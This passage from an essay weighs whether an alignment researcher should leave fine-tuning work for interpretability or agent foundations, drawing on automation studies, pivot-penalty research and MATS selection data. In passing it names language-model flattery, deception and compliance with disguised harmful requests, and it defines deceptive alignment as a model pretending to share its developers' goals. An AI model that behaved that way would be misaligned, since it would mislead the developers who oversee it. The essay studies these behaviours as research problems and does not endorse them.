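This is correct, but it guarantees less than it seems to. Ricardo assumed that English workers and capital would mostly stay in England. He noted that if they could move freely, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. AI agents are much easier to move than workers, because companies can run as many copies as they have computing power for. The Econlib article cites a model by Restrepo (2025) in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. Our researcher cares about more than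 her wage, but the same logic applies to the good she does. If an agent could do her work for $20, she saves the field about $20 by doing it herself.

### How much is more code worth?

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and says that human review has become a bottleneck.

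Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated how much more research those engineers and researchers were producing. The simplest version of the model is

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be a half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, research output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. After allowing for the possibility that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa settles on about 2.5 times. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, which Kwa thinks possible, the figure drops to around 2.

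The formula includes both of the effects Ana has to weigh. In the simplest version, an extra line of code is worth only about 35 percent of what it used to be (2.8 divided by 8), but a researcher produces eight times as many lines in an hour, so an hour of coding is worth 2.8 times as much as before. An hour of her other work is also worth 2.8 times as much, because there is more code for it to guide. Since both kinds of work gain equally in value, she should still spend half her time coding.

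The two effects wouldn't cancel if coding and the rest of the job were closer complements, like left and right shoes. More code would then be of little use without more of everything else, and researchers would spend less of their time coding. If the two were closer substitutes, researchers would spend more of their time coding. Kwa tried both possibilities. In one, coding has become 23 times faster and now takes up 17 percent of researchers' time. In another, it has become about 5 times faster and takes up 83 percent. Total research output is estimated to be nearly the same in both, at 2.75 and 2.91 times what it was. Both are also consistent with eight times as much code, so we can't tell from that figure which effect is stronger. Data on how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time would be much more informative. But those data would cover coding and other tasks within one job, so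 they would be only a rough guide to choosing between two research agendas.

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, how AI tools had affected their work between February and April. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR had expected such a gap because people use AI for tasks that have become quick to do but were never very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

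If Ana were like the median respondent, her 30 units of prosaic work would be worth between 14 and 20 of the old units. At the original value ratio of 1.5, a year of cognition-focused work would be worth 6. Each unit is worth less than before, but its value has fallen more slowly than her output has grown, so she has more reason to stay. If AI helped equally with cognition-focused work, her choice would be the same as without AI.

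I wouldn't put much weight on these numbers. Participants in an earlier METR study overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by 40 percentage points on average, and only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed for the new survey replied. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Respondents also reported on their own work. If every prosaic researcher speeds up at once, the field may run short of useful experiments, and no respondent would notice that in their own output.

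### Agents that do prosaic alignment

A study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, comes closer to our researcher's own job. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten familiar problems in language models, such as flattery, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and checked the results on several benchmarks. The best methods improved the models on all ten problems and also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

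Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each one, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people earned $150. When Chen and colleagues gave new agents a human idea to start from, the agents did no better than those that chose their own direction.

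The contest was not quite fair, as the paper acknowledges, because the people could not see their scores and try again, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But agents would also make many attempts and keep the best one in practice, and at $4 an hour a laboratory can afford that. When a problem already has good benchmarks, one more human idea for a training method is probably worth much less than two years ago.

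But the agents did not choose the problems or build the benchmarks. People also chose the question and wrote the scoring rules in an earlier experiment at Anthropic on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential in a week. Agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing power, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

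Devising a test is also prosaic alignment. In the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, the useful step was thinking to test the models on cases where the charter and profit pointed to different ships. Once somebody had written that test, agents could have tried hundreds of ways to improve the score. A single value ratio for all prosaic work is therefore misleading, because agents have lowered the value of improving a score on a given test much more than the value of noticing that the test is the wrong one.

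### What remains scarce

Employers in the field expect something similar. In late 2025 MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations mostly wanted what MATS calls Iterators, people who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. MATS describes research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to find.

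The interviews are somewhat reassuring for someone with six years of experience. Interviewees reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they can see when an agent has designed something badly. Junior engineers often accept poor code that somebody later has to rewrite. Organisations are also short of senior people who can supervise others. Our researcher could catch some of the bad designs and do some of the supervising, and much of her value in both roles would come from judgment she formed by doing the work that agents now do.

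But the interviews don't show which agenda she should choose, since a Connector could start a new line of research in prosaic alignment as easily as in the study of AI cognition. MATS also presents its findings as impressions, not measurements. A reader who asked how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked.

Several writers on automated alignment research expect agents to have more trouble when answers are hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of drawing correct conclusions about alignment from experiments that only measure a proxy for it, and warns that agents' mistakes on such tasks may be harder to spot than people's. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* agrees that conceptual research is harder to evaluate than experiments, but is more hopeful, arguing that agents that can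 run experiments could do much of the work needed to automate the rest. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning against benchmarks should speed up before agent foundations.

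Much of the research on AI cognition is also engineering, so AI's ability to write code isn't in itself a reason to move into it. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* warns that if agents speed up only the experiments in a field whose researchers don't know what to measure, the result will be a lot of poor research. Its example is mechanistic interpretability, which changed course partly because researchers outside the field criticised it. An interpretability researcher who mainly runs standard tools on new models is about as exposed to automation as someone who mainly fine-tunes them.

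Taste may not stay scarce for long either. Anthropic describes it as an area of human comparative advantage only "for now". The company took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had made a wrong turn, and had its models suggest a next step. Another model, which was shown how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Using only wrong turns favoured the models. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. That is a large gap, but the first figure rose by 13 points in five months, and our researcher is planning for three years.

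### Mathematics is no refuge

Someone who expects AI agents to take over engineering might move to agent foundations because proofs seem safer from automation. In March 2026 there was still some evidence for this. David Demitri Africa (2026) predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI would take over well-defined mathematical work 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning, so theorists would stay essential for longer. The best model at the time scored 37.5 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems.

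But the best score on that tier had been only about 10 percent a few months earlier, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The open problems Levine offers to mathematicians new to AI safety are probably now within reach of AI too, because somebody has already stated them precisely.

Africa's other prediction has held up better. He argued that alignment research is short of people who can turn a vague worry into a precise question, and that AI would not replace their judgment within 18 months. One of his examples is "deceptive alignment", roughly a model pretending to share its developers' goals. Somebody has to define it precisely enough to write a test and be confident that the test measures the right thing. An AI system can suggest 20 definitions in a minute, but a researcher still has to decide which one captures her worry. Africa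 writes that three of five research agendas in his own organisation had not yet found the right precise questions.

This makes agent foundations a little easier for our researcher to enter. She no longer has to compete with mathematicians at proving things, since an AI system can do much of that for both of them. But she would have to become good at choosing what to prove, and she can't tell from a proof's correctness whether she has chosen well. For example, the proof that two FairBots cooperate is correct whether or not real AI systems will ever be able to read each other's source code.

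## How much do scientists lose when they change fields?

We made up the numbers for our researcher, such as 10 units for staying and 8 for switching. To replace them, she would need to know how much worse people do when they move to an unfamiliar subject. Economists have studied this in medicine, in mathematics and across science as a whole. They often report large losses, but their estimates vary widely.

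In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, and 1.7 million American patents. They found that new work has less impact the further it is from its authors' previous work, and they call this the pivot penalty.

### Measuring a pivot

Hill and colleagues use references to measure how far a paper is from its author's earlier work. They count how often the paper cites each of about 40,000 journals, and make the same count for everything the author published in the previous three years. The pivot size is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. To calculate the cosine similarity, they multiply the two counts for each journal, add up the results, and divide the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts).

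Suppose our researcher's recent papers cited a machine-learning journal 8 times and a linguistics journal 6 times, so her list has length 10. If her next paper cites the machine-learning journal 6 times and a logic journal 8 times, its list also has length 10. Only the machine-learning journal appears on both lists, and 8 × 6 = 48, so the pivot size is 1 − 48/100, or 0.52. The pivot size would be 0.2 for a paper that cited only the machine-learning journal and 1 for a paper that cited only the logic journal.

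A paper counts as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5 percent for its field and year. In a linear fit to papers from 2010, the hit rate falls from 9.1 percent at a pivot size of 0 to 2.2 percent at a pivot size of 1. Papers with the smallest pivots also average about 30 percent more citations than the mean for their field and year, while those with the largest pivots average about 55 percent fewer.

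These figures leave out work that never gets published. Among preprints posted between 2015 and 2018, nearly all with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest pivots did.

The penalty appears in 93.5 percent of scientific fields and has grown since 1970 in 88 percent. Newcomers may now have more to learn before they can contribute, though the trend alone can't show that. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors tend to produce more hits, but their hit rates still fall as the pivot gets larger. Hit rates also fall with larger pivots for papers both with and without grants.

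Papers with small pivots are three to seven times as likely as papers with large ones to reach the highest levels of citation, even though large pivots tend to bring together sources that researchers rarely combine. The gap is wider for the top 0.1 percent than for the top 10 percent. This difference counts against giving Ana a large chance of a 500-unit discovery just because she would be new to AI cognition. It is weaker evidence about a discovery that other researchers would fail to notice.

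### Is it the move or the person who moves?

Less able researchers may change subject more often, which would make changing subject look more harmful than it is. To check this, Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with the same researcher's other papers. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, the hit rate fell by 7.5 percentage points from the smallest possible pivot to the largest across all researchers, but by only 4.1 points in the within-researcher comparison. So nearly half of the apparent penalty came from differences between researchers.

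Among papers by the same researcher in the same journal, the fall was 3.1 points. Part of the penalty may therefore arise because researchers who pivot can't get into journals with as many readers. But comparing papers within the same journal may understate the penalty, since weak papers are also less likely to get into good journals.

Comparing a scientist's papers with each other may still not show how a change of field would go, because a paper far from their usual subject may be a side project or a favour to a colleague who needed a statistician. Such papers could do badly even if a wholehearted move to the new subject would have gone well.

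Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed researchers to move. When a journal retracts a paper, people who have built on it have a reason to work on something else, though they did nothing wrong. Hill and colleagues studied 18,505 researchers who had cited a paper at least twice before its retraction, leaving out the paper's own authors. They compared this group with researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year and had published at a similar rate. After the retraction, the affected researchers' average pivot size rose by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

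If the extra pivoting caused the whole fall, a full pivot from 0 to 1 lowers the hit rate by about 19 points, two and a half times the figure from comparing everyone. The 19-point estimate is probably too high, because a retraction also makes part of what these researchers knew less useful, so someone who had kept to the same subject might also have produced fewer hits.

A smaller test comes from psychology, where a large project in 2015 tried to replicate 100 findings and 64 failed. The hit rate of 843 researchers who had relied on the failed findings fell by 1.5 percentage points, while their pivot size rose by only 0.014. Dividing the first change by the second, as before, implies that a full pivot lowers the chance of a hit by about 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, and the hit rate may also have fallen because interest in the researchers' whole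 area declined.

The table shows the loss that each slope would imply for a change of field. A paper's pivot size averages about 0.7 when its broad field is new to the researcher, and about 0.5 otherwise. The last column compares the loss with the average hit rate of 5 percent.

| Comparison | Fall in hit rate for a full pivot | Fall for a change of field (0.5 to 0.7) | Share of a 5 percent hit rate |
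|---|---|---|---|
| Different researchers | 7.5 points | 1.5 points | 30 percent |
| The same researcher's papers | 4.1 points | 0.8 points | 17 percent |
| The same researcher in the same journal | 3.1 points | 0.6 points | 12 percent |
| Researchers affected by retractions | 19.1 points | 3.8 points | 76 percent |

Hill and colleagues put the penalty for changing fields at about 40 percent, based on recent years, when it was steeper, but their figure doesn't control for differences between researchers. For a researcher who moves by choice and keeps her skills, the second row seems closer to the right comparison, although the penalty may have grown since 2010 and the data still include side projects.

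COVID-19 gave researchers a reason to move towards a subject instead of away from one. In 2020 they published about 95,500 papers on it, averaging 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields. These papers were too new to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues predicted each paper's chance of becoming a hit from its journal's record. COVID-19 papers by people who had moved further appeared in less influential journals. This held after adjusting for team size, funding, and the authors' age and earlier impact, and when comparing papers by the same person.

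The pandemic is less useful than retractions for separating the effect of changing fields from the traits of the researchers who change. It affected all of science at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and researchers chose whether to respond. But a loss of interest in the new subject can't explain what researchers lost in these pivots.

### Would it have been easier to move earlier?

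There is not much evidence that switching in her first year would have helped our researcher. When Hill and colleagues compared different people, the penalty rose slightly with experience, by about 16 percent of its starting size over ten years. When they compared people with themselves, among authors who had published at the same rate, the penalty for a full pivot was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 points in years four to nine and 3.1 points after that. These differences are small enough to be chance.

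A newer study, *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026), examined all 171,347 PhD applications to a large public research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. After adjusting for grades and other differences, an average-sized pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, a relative drop of about 5 percent.

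Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average-sized pivot graduated more slowly. Their rate of graduation at any given time was about 11 percent lower, with a margin of error from 1 to 19 percent. But they published about as much as the other students, were cited about as often, and were no more likely to be among the most cited in their year.

This suggests that people can catch up if they get several years of training and a supervisor in the new field. However, admissions committees had already rejected many of the applicants they thought least likely to cope, which weakens this evidence. The researchers also found signs that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field removed most of the admissions penalty, but this result was not statistically significant on their main measure.

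Whether the penalty is temporary matters a great deal to an established researcher. Hill and colleagues' main measure compares each paper with its author's previous three years of work. If our researcher spent three years publishing only on interpretability, another interpretability paper would have a small pivot size, even if she still knew less than people who had always worked on it. They also found a penalty when they compared each paper with everything its author had published before. Neither comparison measures how long one person takes to recover after a switch.

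### Where the Soviet mathematicians' rivals went

The pivot penalty is a loss of impact per paper. A researcher who moves may also write fewer papers, because she has to learn new methods first. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) found that mathematicians who changed topic took longer to produce their next paper than those who stayed with familiar topics.

Their study is about what happened to American mathematics after the Soviet Union collapsed. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, about a tenth of the total, emigrated after 1992, and around a third of them eventually settled in the United States. These immigrants specialised in different fields from their new colleagues. Partial and ordinary differential equations, for example, made up 18 percent of Soviet papers in the late 1980s but only 5 percent of American ones. American mathematicians therefore suddenly faced many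 strong new competitors in some fields and few in others.

New colleagues could have made a field more attractive by bringing ideas that everyone there could use, or less attractive by competing for jobs and attention and taking the best problems. Borjas and Doran could tell which effect was stronger from whether people moved into or out of the field. Since changing topics also sets a mathematician back, she should leave a field she had chosen only if the newcomers harm her more than moving would.

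Borjas and Doran divided mathematics into the ten most popular Soviet fields and the rest. Before the Soviet Union collapsed, Americans who had started out in one of the ten fields wrote between 30 and 35 percent of their later papers outside them. By 2005 the figure was about 50 percent. Americans who had started in the other fields didn't move towards the Soviet ones. Comparing the two groups and adjusting for experience, they estimate that the arrival of Soviet mathematicians raised the probability of leaving by about 12 percentage points. New mathematicians also avoided the crowded fields, and the share whose first paper was in one of the ten fell from 32 to 25 percent.

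Many of the moves to a completely new area began about five years after the arrivals, which Borjas and Doran say is roughly how long it took to retool. The delay before the next paper also grew for mathematicians who faced the most competition. Borjas and Doran suggest this was because too many people were trying to leave the same narrow area for another at once. The more productive mathematicians were less likely to move, but those who did lost less time.

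Like the Soviet arrivals, AI agents that run fine-tuning experiments add a lot of new labour to particular parts of a field. If prosaic researchers all respond by moving to interpretability, they may crowd each other there, as Ana and Ben did when each switched without knowing about the other. The Soviet mathematicians mostly kept to their own specialities, but AI agents may follow the researchers into interpretability.

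### What would it take to make a scientist move?

Medical researchers seem to need a lot of persuading to change fields. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers studied competitions in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research, invited proposals on narrow topics. A typical competition offered $2–3 million for work on a topic such as brain tumours in children. Myers used software to score how similar each competition's description was to scientists' earlier papers, and looked at who applied.

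Myers then estimated that expected NIH funding would have to quadruple to make up for a move of one standard deviation to a less familiar topic. Such a move is smaller than it sounds, because it is the difference between an unusually close next project and an average one. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, an unusually close project would be testing a dengue vaccine in the same kind of monkey. An average one would be testing a DNA vaccine against an AIDS-like virus, again in monkeys.

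According to Myers's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a scientist would expect about $4 million in research funding, not salary, in return for changing 30 percent of her research direction. That is more than any of the NIH's common grants.

Winning did change what people worked on. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and on subjects closer to what the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four or five years. But Myers also found that the competitions attracted more productive scientists, which may have been enough to justify the extra cost.

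Myers studied whether people were willing to move, so the $4 million should not be treated as a measure of lost skill. They may have been unwilling for several reasons. Some would have needed new equipment, and a single piece for a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000. Others may have known too little about the new topic, liked the old one, or been honouring a sunk cost. Our researcher could run many interpretability experiments on the computers she already uses, so the need for equipment hardly applies to her. If she is honouring a sunk cost, that is a reason to distrust her reluctance.

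### Alignment is not like most of science

Moving to interpretability could be a smaller pivot than the average change of field for our researcher, because an interpretability paper might cite many of the same sources as their fine-tuning papers. A paper on agent foundations might cite almost none of those sources, so moving there could be close to the largest pivot possible.

She couldn't reliably calculate either pivot size with Hill and colleagues' method. Computer scientists publish much of their work in conference proceedings, and databases often list each year's proceedings as a separate journal. Someone who cites the same conference every year can therefore appear to be changing subject. Hill and colleagues give this as a likely reason why pivots seem to help in three small areas of computer science but carry the usual penalty in the larger ones. Much alignment research also appears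 in blog posts, which their data don't cover.

Citations show how much attention a paper received from other researchers, which is a poor measure of what an alignment researcher cares about. An excellent paper on an important problem may get few citations because few people work on that problem. A test that leads one company not to release a dangerous model might never be cited. A popular method could also be cited widely even though it makes models seem safer than they are.

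Hill and colleagues also have some evidence that doesn't depend on citations by other scientists. Patents further from the inventor's previous work raise the owner's share price by less on the day they are granted, and papers with large pivots are less likely to be used in later patents. So the penalty isn't only a matter of academic fashion. But a patent's value to shareholders is no better than a citation count as a measure of how much research contributes to AI safety.

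In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (The Unjournal, April 2025), a review of an earlier version of the paper, the evaluator suggested that the rewards of pivoting might arrive at a different time and thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. Hill and colleagues find a similar penalty whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, which partly addresses the concern about timing but not the one about benefits.

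Switching to the study of AI cognition may be easier because the field is young and a newcomer has less to catch up on. None of these studies compares old fields with young ones directly. COVID-19 research comes closest, because nobody had years of experience with that virus. Hit rates fell with pivot size in about 60 percent of fields for papers on COVID-19, compared with about 90 percent for other papers from 2020. That fits the idea that new subjects are easier to enter, although some fields had so few papers on the virus that their results could easily be chance. A new subject can also depend on old knowledge, which gave virologists a large advantage in 2020 and gives logicians one in agent foundations.

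It is hard to learn from these studies whether a researcher should accept the penalty to work on something more important. Hill and colleagues compare each paper only with others from the same field and year, so about 5 percent of papers are hits in every field, however important the field is. If a researcher left a trivial field for a vital one, their data would reflect the penalty for being new but not the greater importance of her work. A move that cut the amount of useful work she did by 40 percent would still be worthwhile if each unit of the new work were worth more than about 1.7 units of the old.

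## Do machine-learning engineering skills carry over to the study of AI cognition?

Hill and colleagues measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the references in their papers, but references are only a rough guide to the skills involved. Two papers can cite the same journals even though one took months of training runs and the other months of algebra. To guess how much she would lose by moving, our researcher has to compare her current tasks with those she would do afterwards.

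Machine-learning engineering skills help with some parts of the study of AI cognition far more than with others. These skills are building, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and running experiments on them reliably at scale. The study of AI cognition involves at least five kinds of task: running experiments, working with activations, forming hypotheses, proving theorems and framing questions.

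### From running experiments to framing questions

Suppose the engineer wants to know what happens inside a small language model when it refuses a harmful request. Daniel Tan's *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024) mentions looking for the answer in Gemma-2b, an open model from Google. She would first give the model a few hundred harmful and harmless requests and record which it refused. She has done this work for six years, so she would notice sooner than a newcomer if half the refusals came from a badly formatted prompt.

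Working with activations would be newer to her, but the basic operations are simple. An activation is a list of numbers, and she might suspect that the model refuses when its activations point strongly in a particular direction. To test this, she would subtract the part of each activation that lies along that direction and see whether the model still refused. If the activation is (5, 0) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3, so the part along the direction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it leaves (3.2, −2.4). Gemma's activations have a couple of thousand numbers instead of two, but the calculation is the same.

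Some work with activations is itself model training. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name, such as a request for medical advice. In the simplest version, training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity.

A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features but copy the activation less accurately. Collecting activations from a large model and training autoencoders at several values of λ is engineering work. Anthropic has published an article called *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. A commenter on *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* thinks that fine-tuning on several processors at once teaches skills that are hard to get from reading. The commenter agrees,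 though, that people without much machine-learning experience should avoid heavy computing, because their mistakes waste so much time.

Engineering helps less with forming hypotheses. A low value of the formula shows that an autoencoder can describe the activations with a few features, but not that the model uses those features itself. Tan complained that interpretability researchers could not agree on what a feature was or how to extract one. When he looked for refusal circuits (sets of connected components that together produce the refusals), he found little of interest. The autoencoder might have been poor, or he might have been wrong to expect a tidy circuit. A better engineer could have trained a better autoencoder, but would still have had to decide what a second failure meant, whereas in fine-tuning a test score usually settles whether the method worked.

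Our researcher would still have some useful hunches. After hundreds of training runs, she knows a good deal about what models learn from their data and how easily they lose it, which helps her begin to explain how a behaviour forms during training.

Proofs are rare in most interpretability work but a large part of agent foundations. Her engineering skill would help her write a proof that a computer can check, since that resembles programming, but it wouldn't help her find one. It would help even less with framing a question. FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove its opponent will, came from treating trust between agents as a matter of provability, an idea nobody would have got from a training run. She might do better at noticing when a theorem assumes something that real models violate.

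| Task | Her engineering skill in mechanistic interpretability | Her engineering skill in agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Helps a lot | Helps, but there are few experiments to run |
| Working with activations | Helps, once she has revised some linear algebra | Seldom needed |
| Forming hypotheses | Helps when the question is about training | Helps a little |
| Proving theorems | Seldom needed | Helps mainly with computer-checked proofs |
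| Framing a question | Helps a little | Helps mainly with spotting unrealistic assumptions |

These entries are judgments, and a different interpretability project could change several. AI agents also complicate the first row. Chen and colleagues had agents run whole series of training experiments, so a logician who moves into interpretability can now get help with the tasks that our researcher used to do much faster.

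Her engineering skills carry over to interpretability by a rough test, which is whether a team working on that agenda would pay extra for them. Anthropic advertises separately for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* and a *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, and one version of the engineer advertisement addresses people who haven't worked on interpretability before. She would probably be a stronger candidate for the engineer job than for the scientist job, which matters if she wants to move because she has her own ideas about which questions are important.

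### A coding test that predicted admission but not performance

MATS, the training programme for new alignment researchers, has tested applicants' coding and later asked mentors to rate the people it admitted, so it is one of the few places with any data on whether coding skill predicts success in alignment research. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), dated 10 May, reports 31 analyses of data from five cohorts of applicants. It is unsigned, and an AI system probably helped to write it, since a note about an error in the data ends with "Saved to project memory". MATS doesn't seem to have published a version under its own name, and the text contradicts the tables in places. The results are interesting, but they aren't a good enough reason to change career.

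Applicants to three cohorts took the same general programming test, made by CodeSignal. According to *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, their scores predicted fairly well who got in. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the three cohorts, which had between 499 and 924 applicants with scores, the AUC was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78.

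Among those who became fellows, test scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings. The rank correlations for the three cohorts were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 1 would mean that the test and the ratings ranked fellows identically and 0 would mean no relation. Only 57, 70 and 71 fellows in these cohorts had both a score and a rating. The average correlation was about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, so a strong positive relation among fellows is unlikely.

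Coding may still be useful in research, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, and MATS had already turned away most of the weak coders. Those who got in despite a low coding score presumably had other strengths.

A made-up programme shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose applicants' research judgment runs from 1 to 5, with all five levels equally common among both good and weak coders, and a mentor's rating equals the fellow's judgment, plus 1 if the fellow codes well. The programme admits good coders whose judgment is 3 or more, but weak coders only if their judgment is 5. The good coders get ratings of 4, 5 and 6, which average 5, and the weak coders all get 5, so coding has no correlation with ratings among fellows even though it adds a full point to every good coder's rating. If the programme had admitted everyone, the good coders would have averaged 4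 and the weak coders 3.

The programme in this example treats good coding as worth two points of judgment when it is worth only one. The analysis's recommendation that MATS drop the test or give it less weight could be sound even if coding helps every fellow who can do it.

Something similar may have happened at MATS. Mentors also rated how well fellows' aims matched the programme's mission, and better coders tended to get lower ratings in all three cohorts, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. I would expect this pattern if weak coders had to be unusually committed to get in. But mentors' ratings of different qualities mostly rose and fell together, as if each mentor had formed one overall impression of each fellow, so I wouldn't read much into the ratings of any single quality.

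Little else in the applications predicted the ratings well either. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, a model that combined coding scores, education and (in the two later cohorts) reviewers' scores accounted for 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings. The accompanying text contradicts the last two figures by putting the share below 25 percent in every cohort. Even 34 percent is probably too high, because a model with several inputs can fit 67 people partly by luck. A fellow's project and relationship with the mentor may matter more than anything on an application form.

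*Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, the part of the analysis closest to our researcher's choice, examines which applicants different mentors wanted for the summer 2026 cohort. An AI system had scored applicants on five attributes. Among people who applied to work on interpretability, those who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics had 3.2 times the odds of a place on some mentor's ranked list, with the other attributes held fixed. The figure was 2.2 for research skill but only 1.3 for machine-learning engineering and 1.1 for software engineering. For mentors who worked on controlling and overseeing AI systems, software engineering had the largest figure, at 1.6.

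Interpretability mentors ranked only 41 of 604 applicants, so these figures are imprecise. They also exclude Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher who selects his fellows separately. Most of the applicants had been through an earlier screen, in which the two kinds of engineering made up 28 percent of the score and mathematics 7 percent. Interpretability mentors may have valued engineering as much as other mentors did, but most of the applicants they could choose from by then were good engineers. If our researcher applied, her engineering would probably get her past the first screen, and after that her mathematics and research record would matter more.

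The screen also included a guess about how well research skill transfers. It counted an applicant's research skill in full if their experience was directly relevant to the work they had applied for, at 85 percent if it was in an adjacent area, and at 60 percent if it was distant. The 60 percent weight is a 40 percent discount, which happens to match the penalty that Hill and colleagues report for changing fields, but somebody chose it for a scoring rubric without evidence.

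Mentors had not yet rated the 2026 cohort, so *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* examines what predicted a place on mentors' lists. The coding test had an AUC of only 0.61, and adding it to the screening score improved the AUC by 0.01. Adding the first part of a test of research taste improved it by 0.05, though the margin of error just included zero. This fits MATS's 2025 interviews, in which employers said research taste was the hardest skill to find. It also fits the task-by-task comparison, in which engineering skills get an experiment run, but its value depends on other skills.

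MATS still advises applicants on its website to improve their machine-learning and software engineering skills, and to practise coding problems if they are applying to mentors who use a coding test. Only 4 to 7 percent of applicants get in, so this is sensible advice for gaining admission, whether or not the test predicts how well they do afterwards.

### Do the hard problems need a physicist?

Mentors' ratings show who did well on the projects mentors offered. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, thinks most alignment projects avoid the problems that matter. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he compares alignment researchers to the drunk in the joke who drops his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there.

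Wentworth imagines two new graduates. The first works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she understands why the problem is so hard, realises that she has made no progress, and leaves for technical governance. The second works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He soon has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the people left in the field will be working on problems that give quick results. Wentworth admits that those could be the right problems, but argues that the field would fill up with people working on them even if they weren't.

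He also thinks that newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see nowhere to begin, turn to something easier and then find a justification for it. In his experience, physicists are more likely to see where to start. He says the work requires roughly the skill of a physics postdoc (a researcher a few years past a doctorate), and that a doctorate in machine learning doesn't give people comparable general technical skill. He doesn't consider the qualification itself important, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. In the comments on the post, he explains that people get started on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools that work there, so they need to know a lot of applied mathematics.

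Wentworth has tried to train people and concludes that nothing replaces years of technical study, although he thinks a motivated person could do most of it alone. If he is right, our researcher's six years of fine-tuning would help her little in agent foundations, and a three-month course would not give her the background she lacks. She could also be one of the people his argument describes, because her skill at producing results may keep her from asking whether they matter.

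His view of interpretability is milder. He told a commenter that he doesn't usually count it as prosaic alignment and that most of it is bad. But he said it could plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if people had about ten times as much time as they seem to have. So his argument about skill counts mainly against moving into agent foundations.

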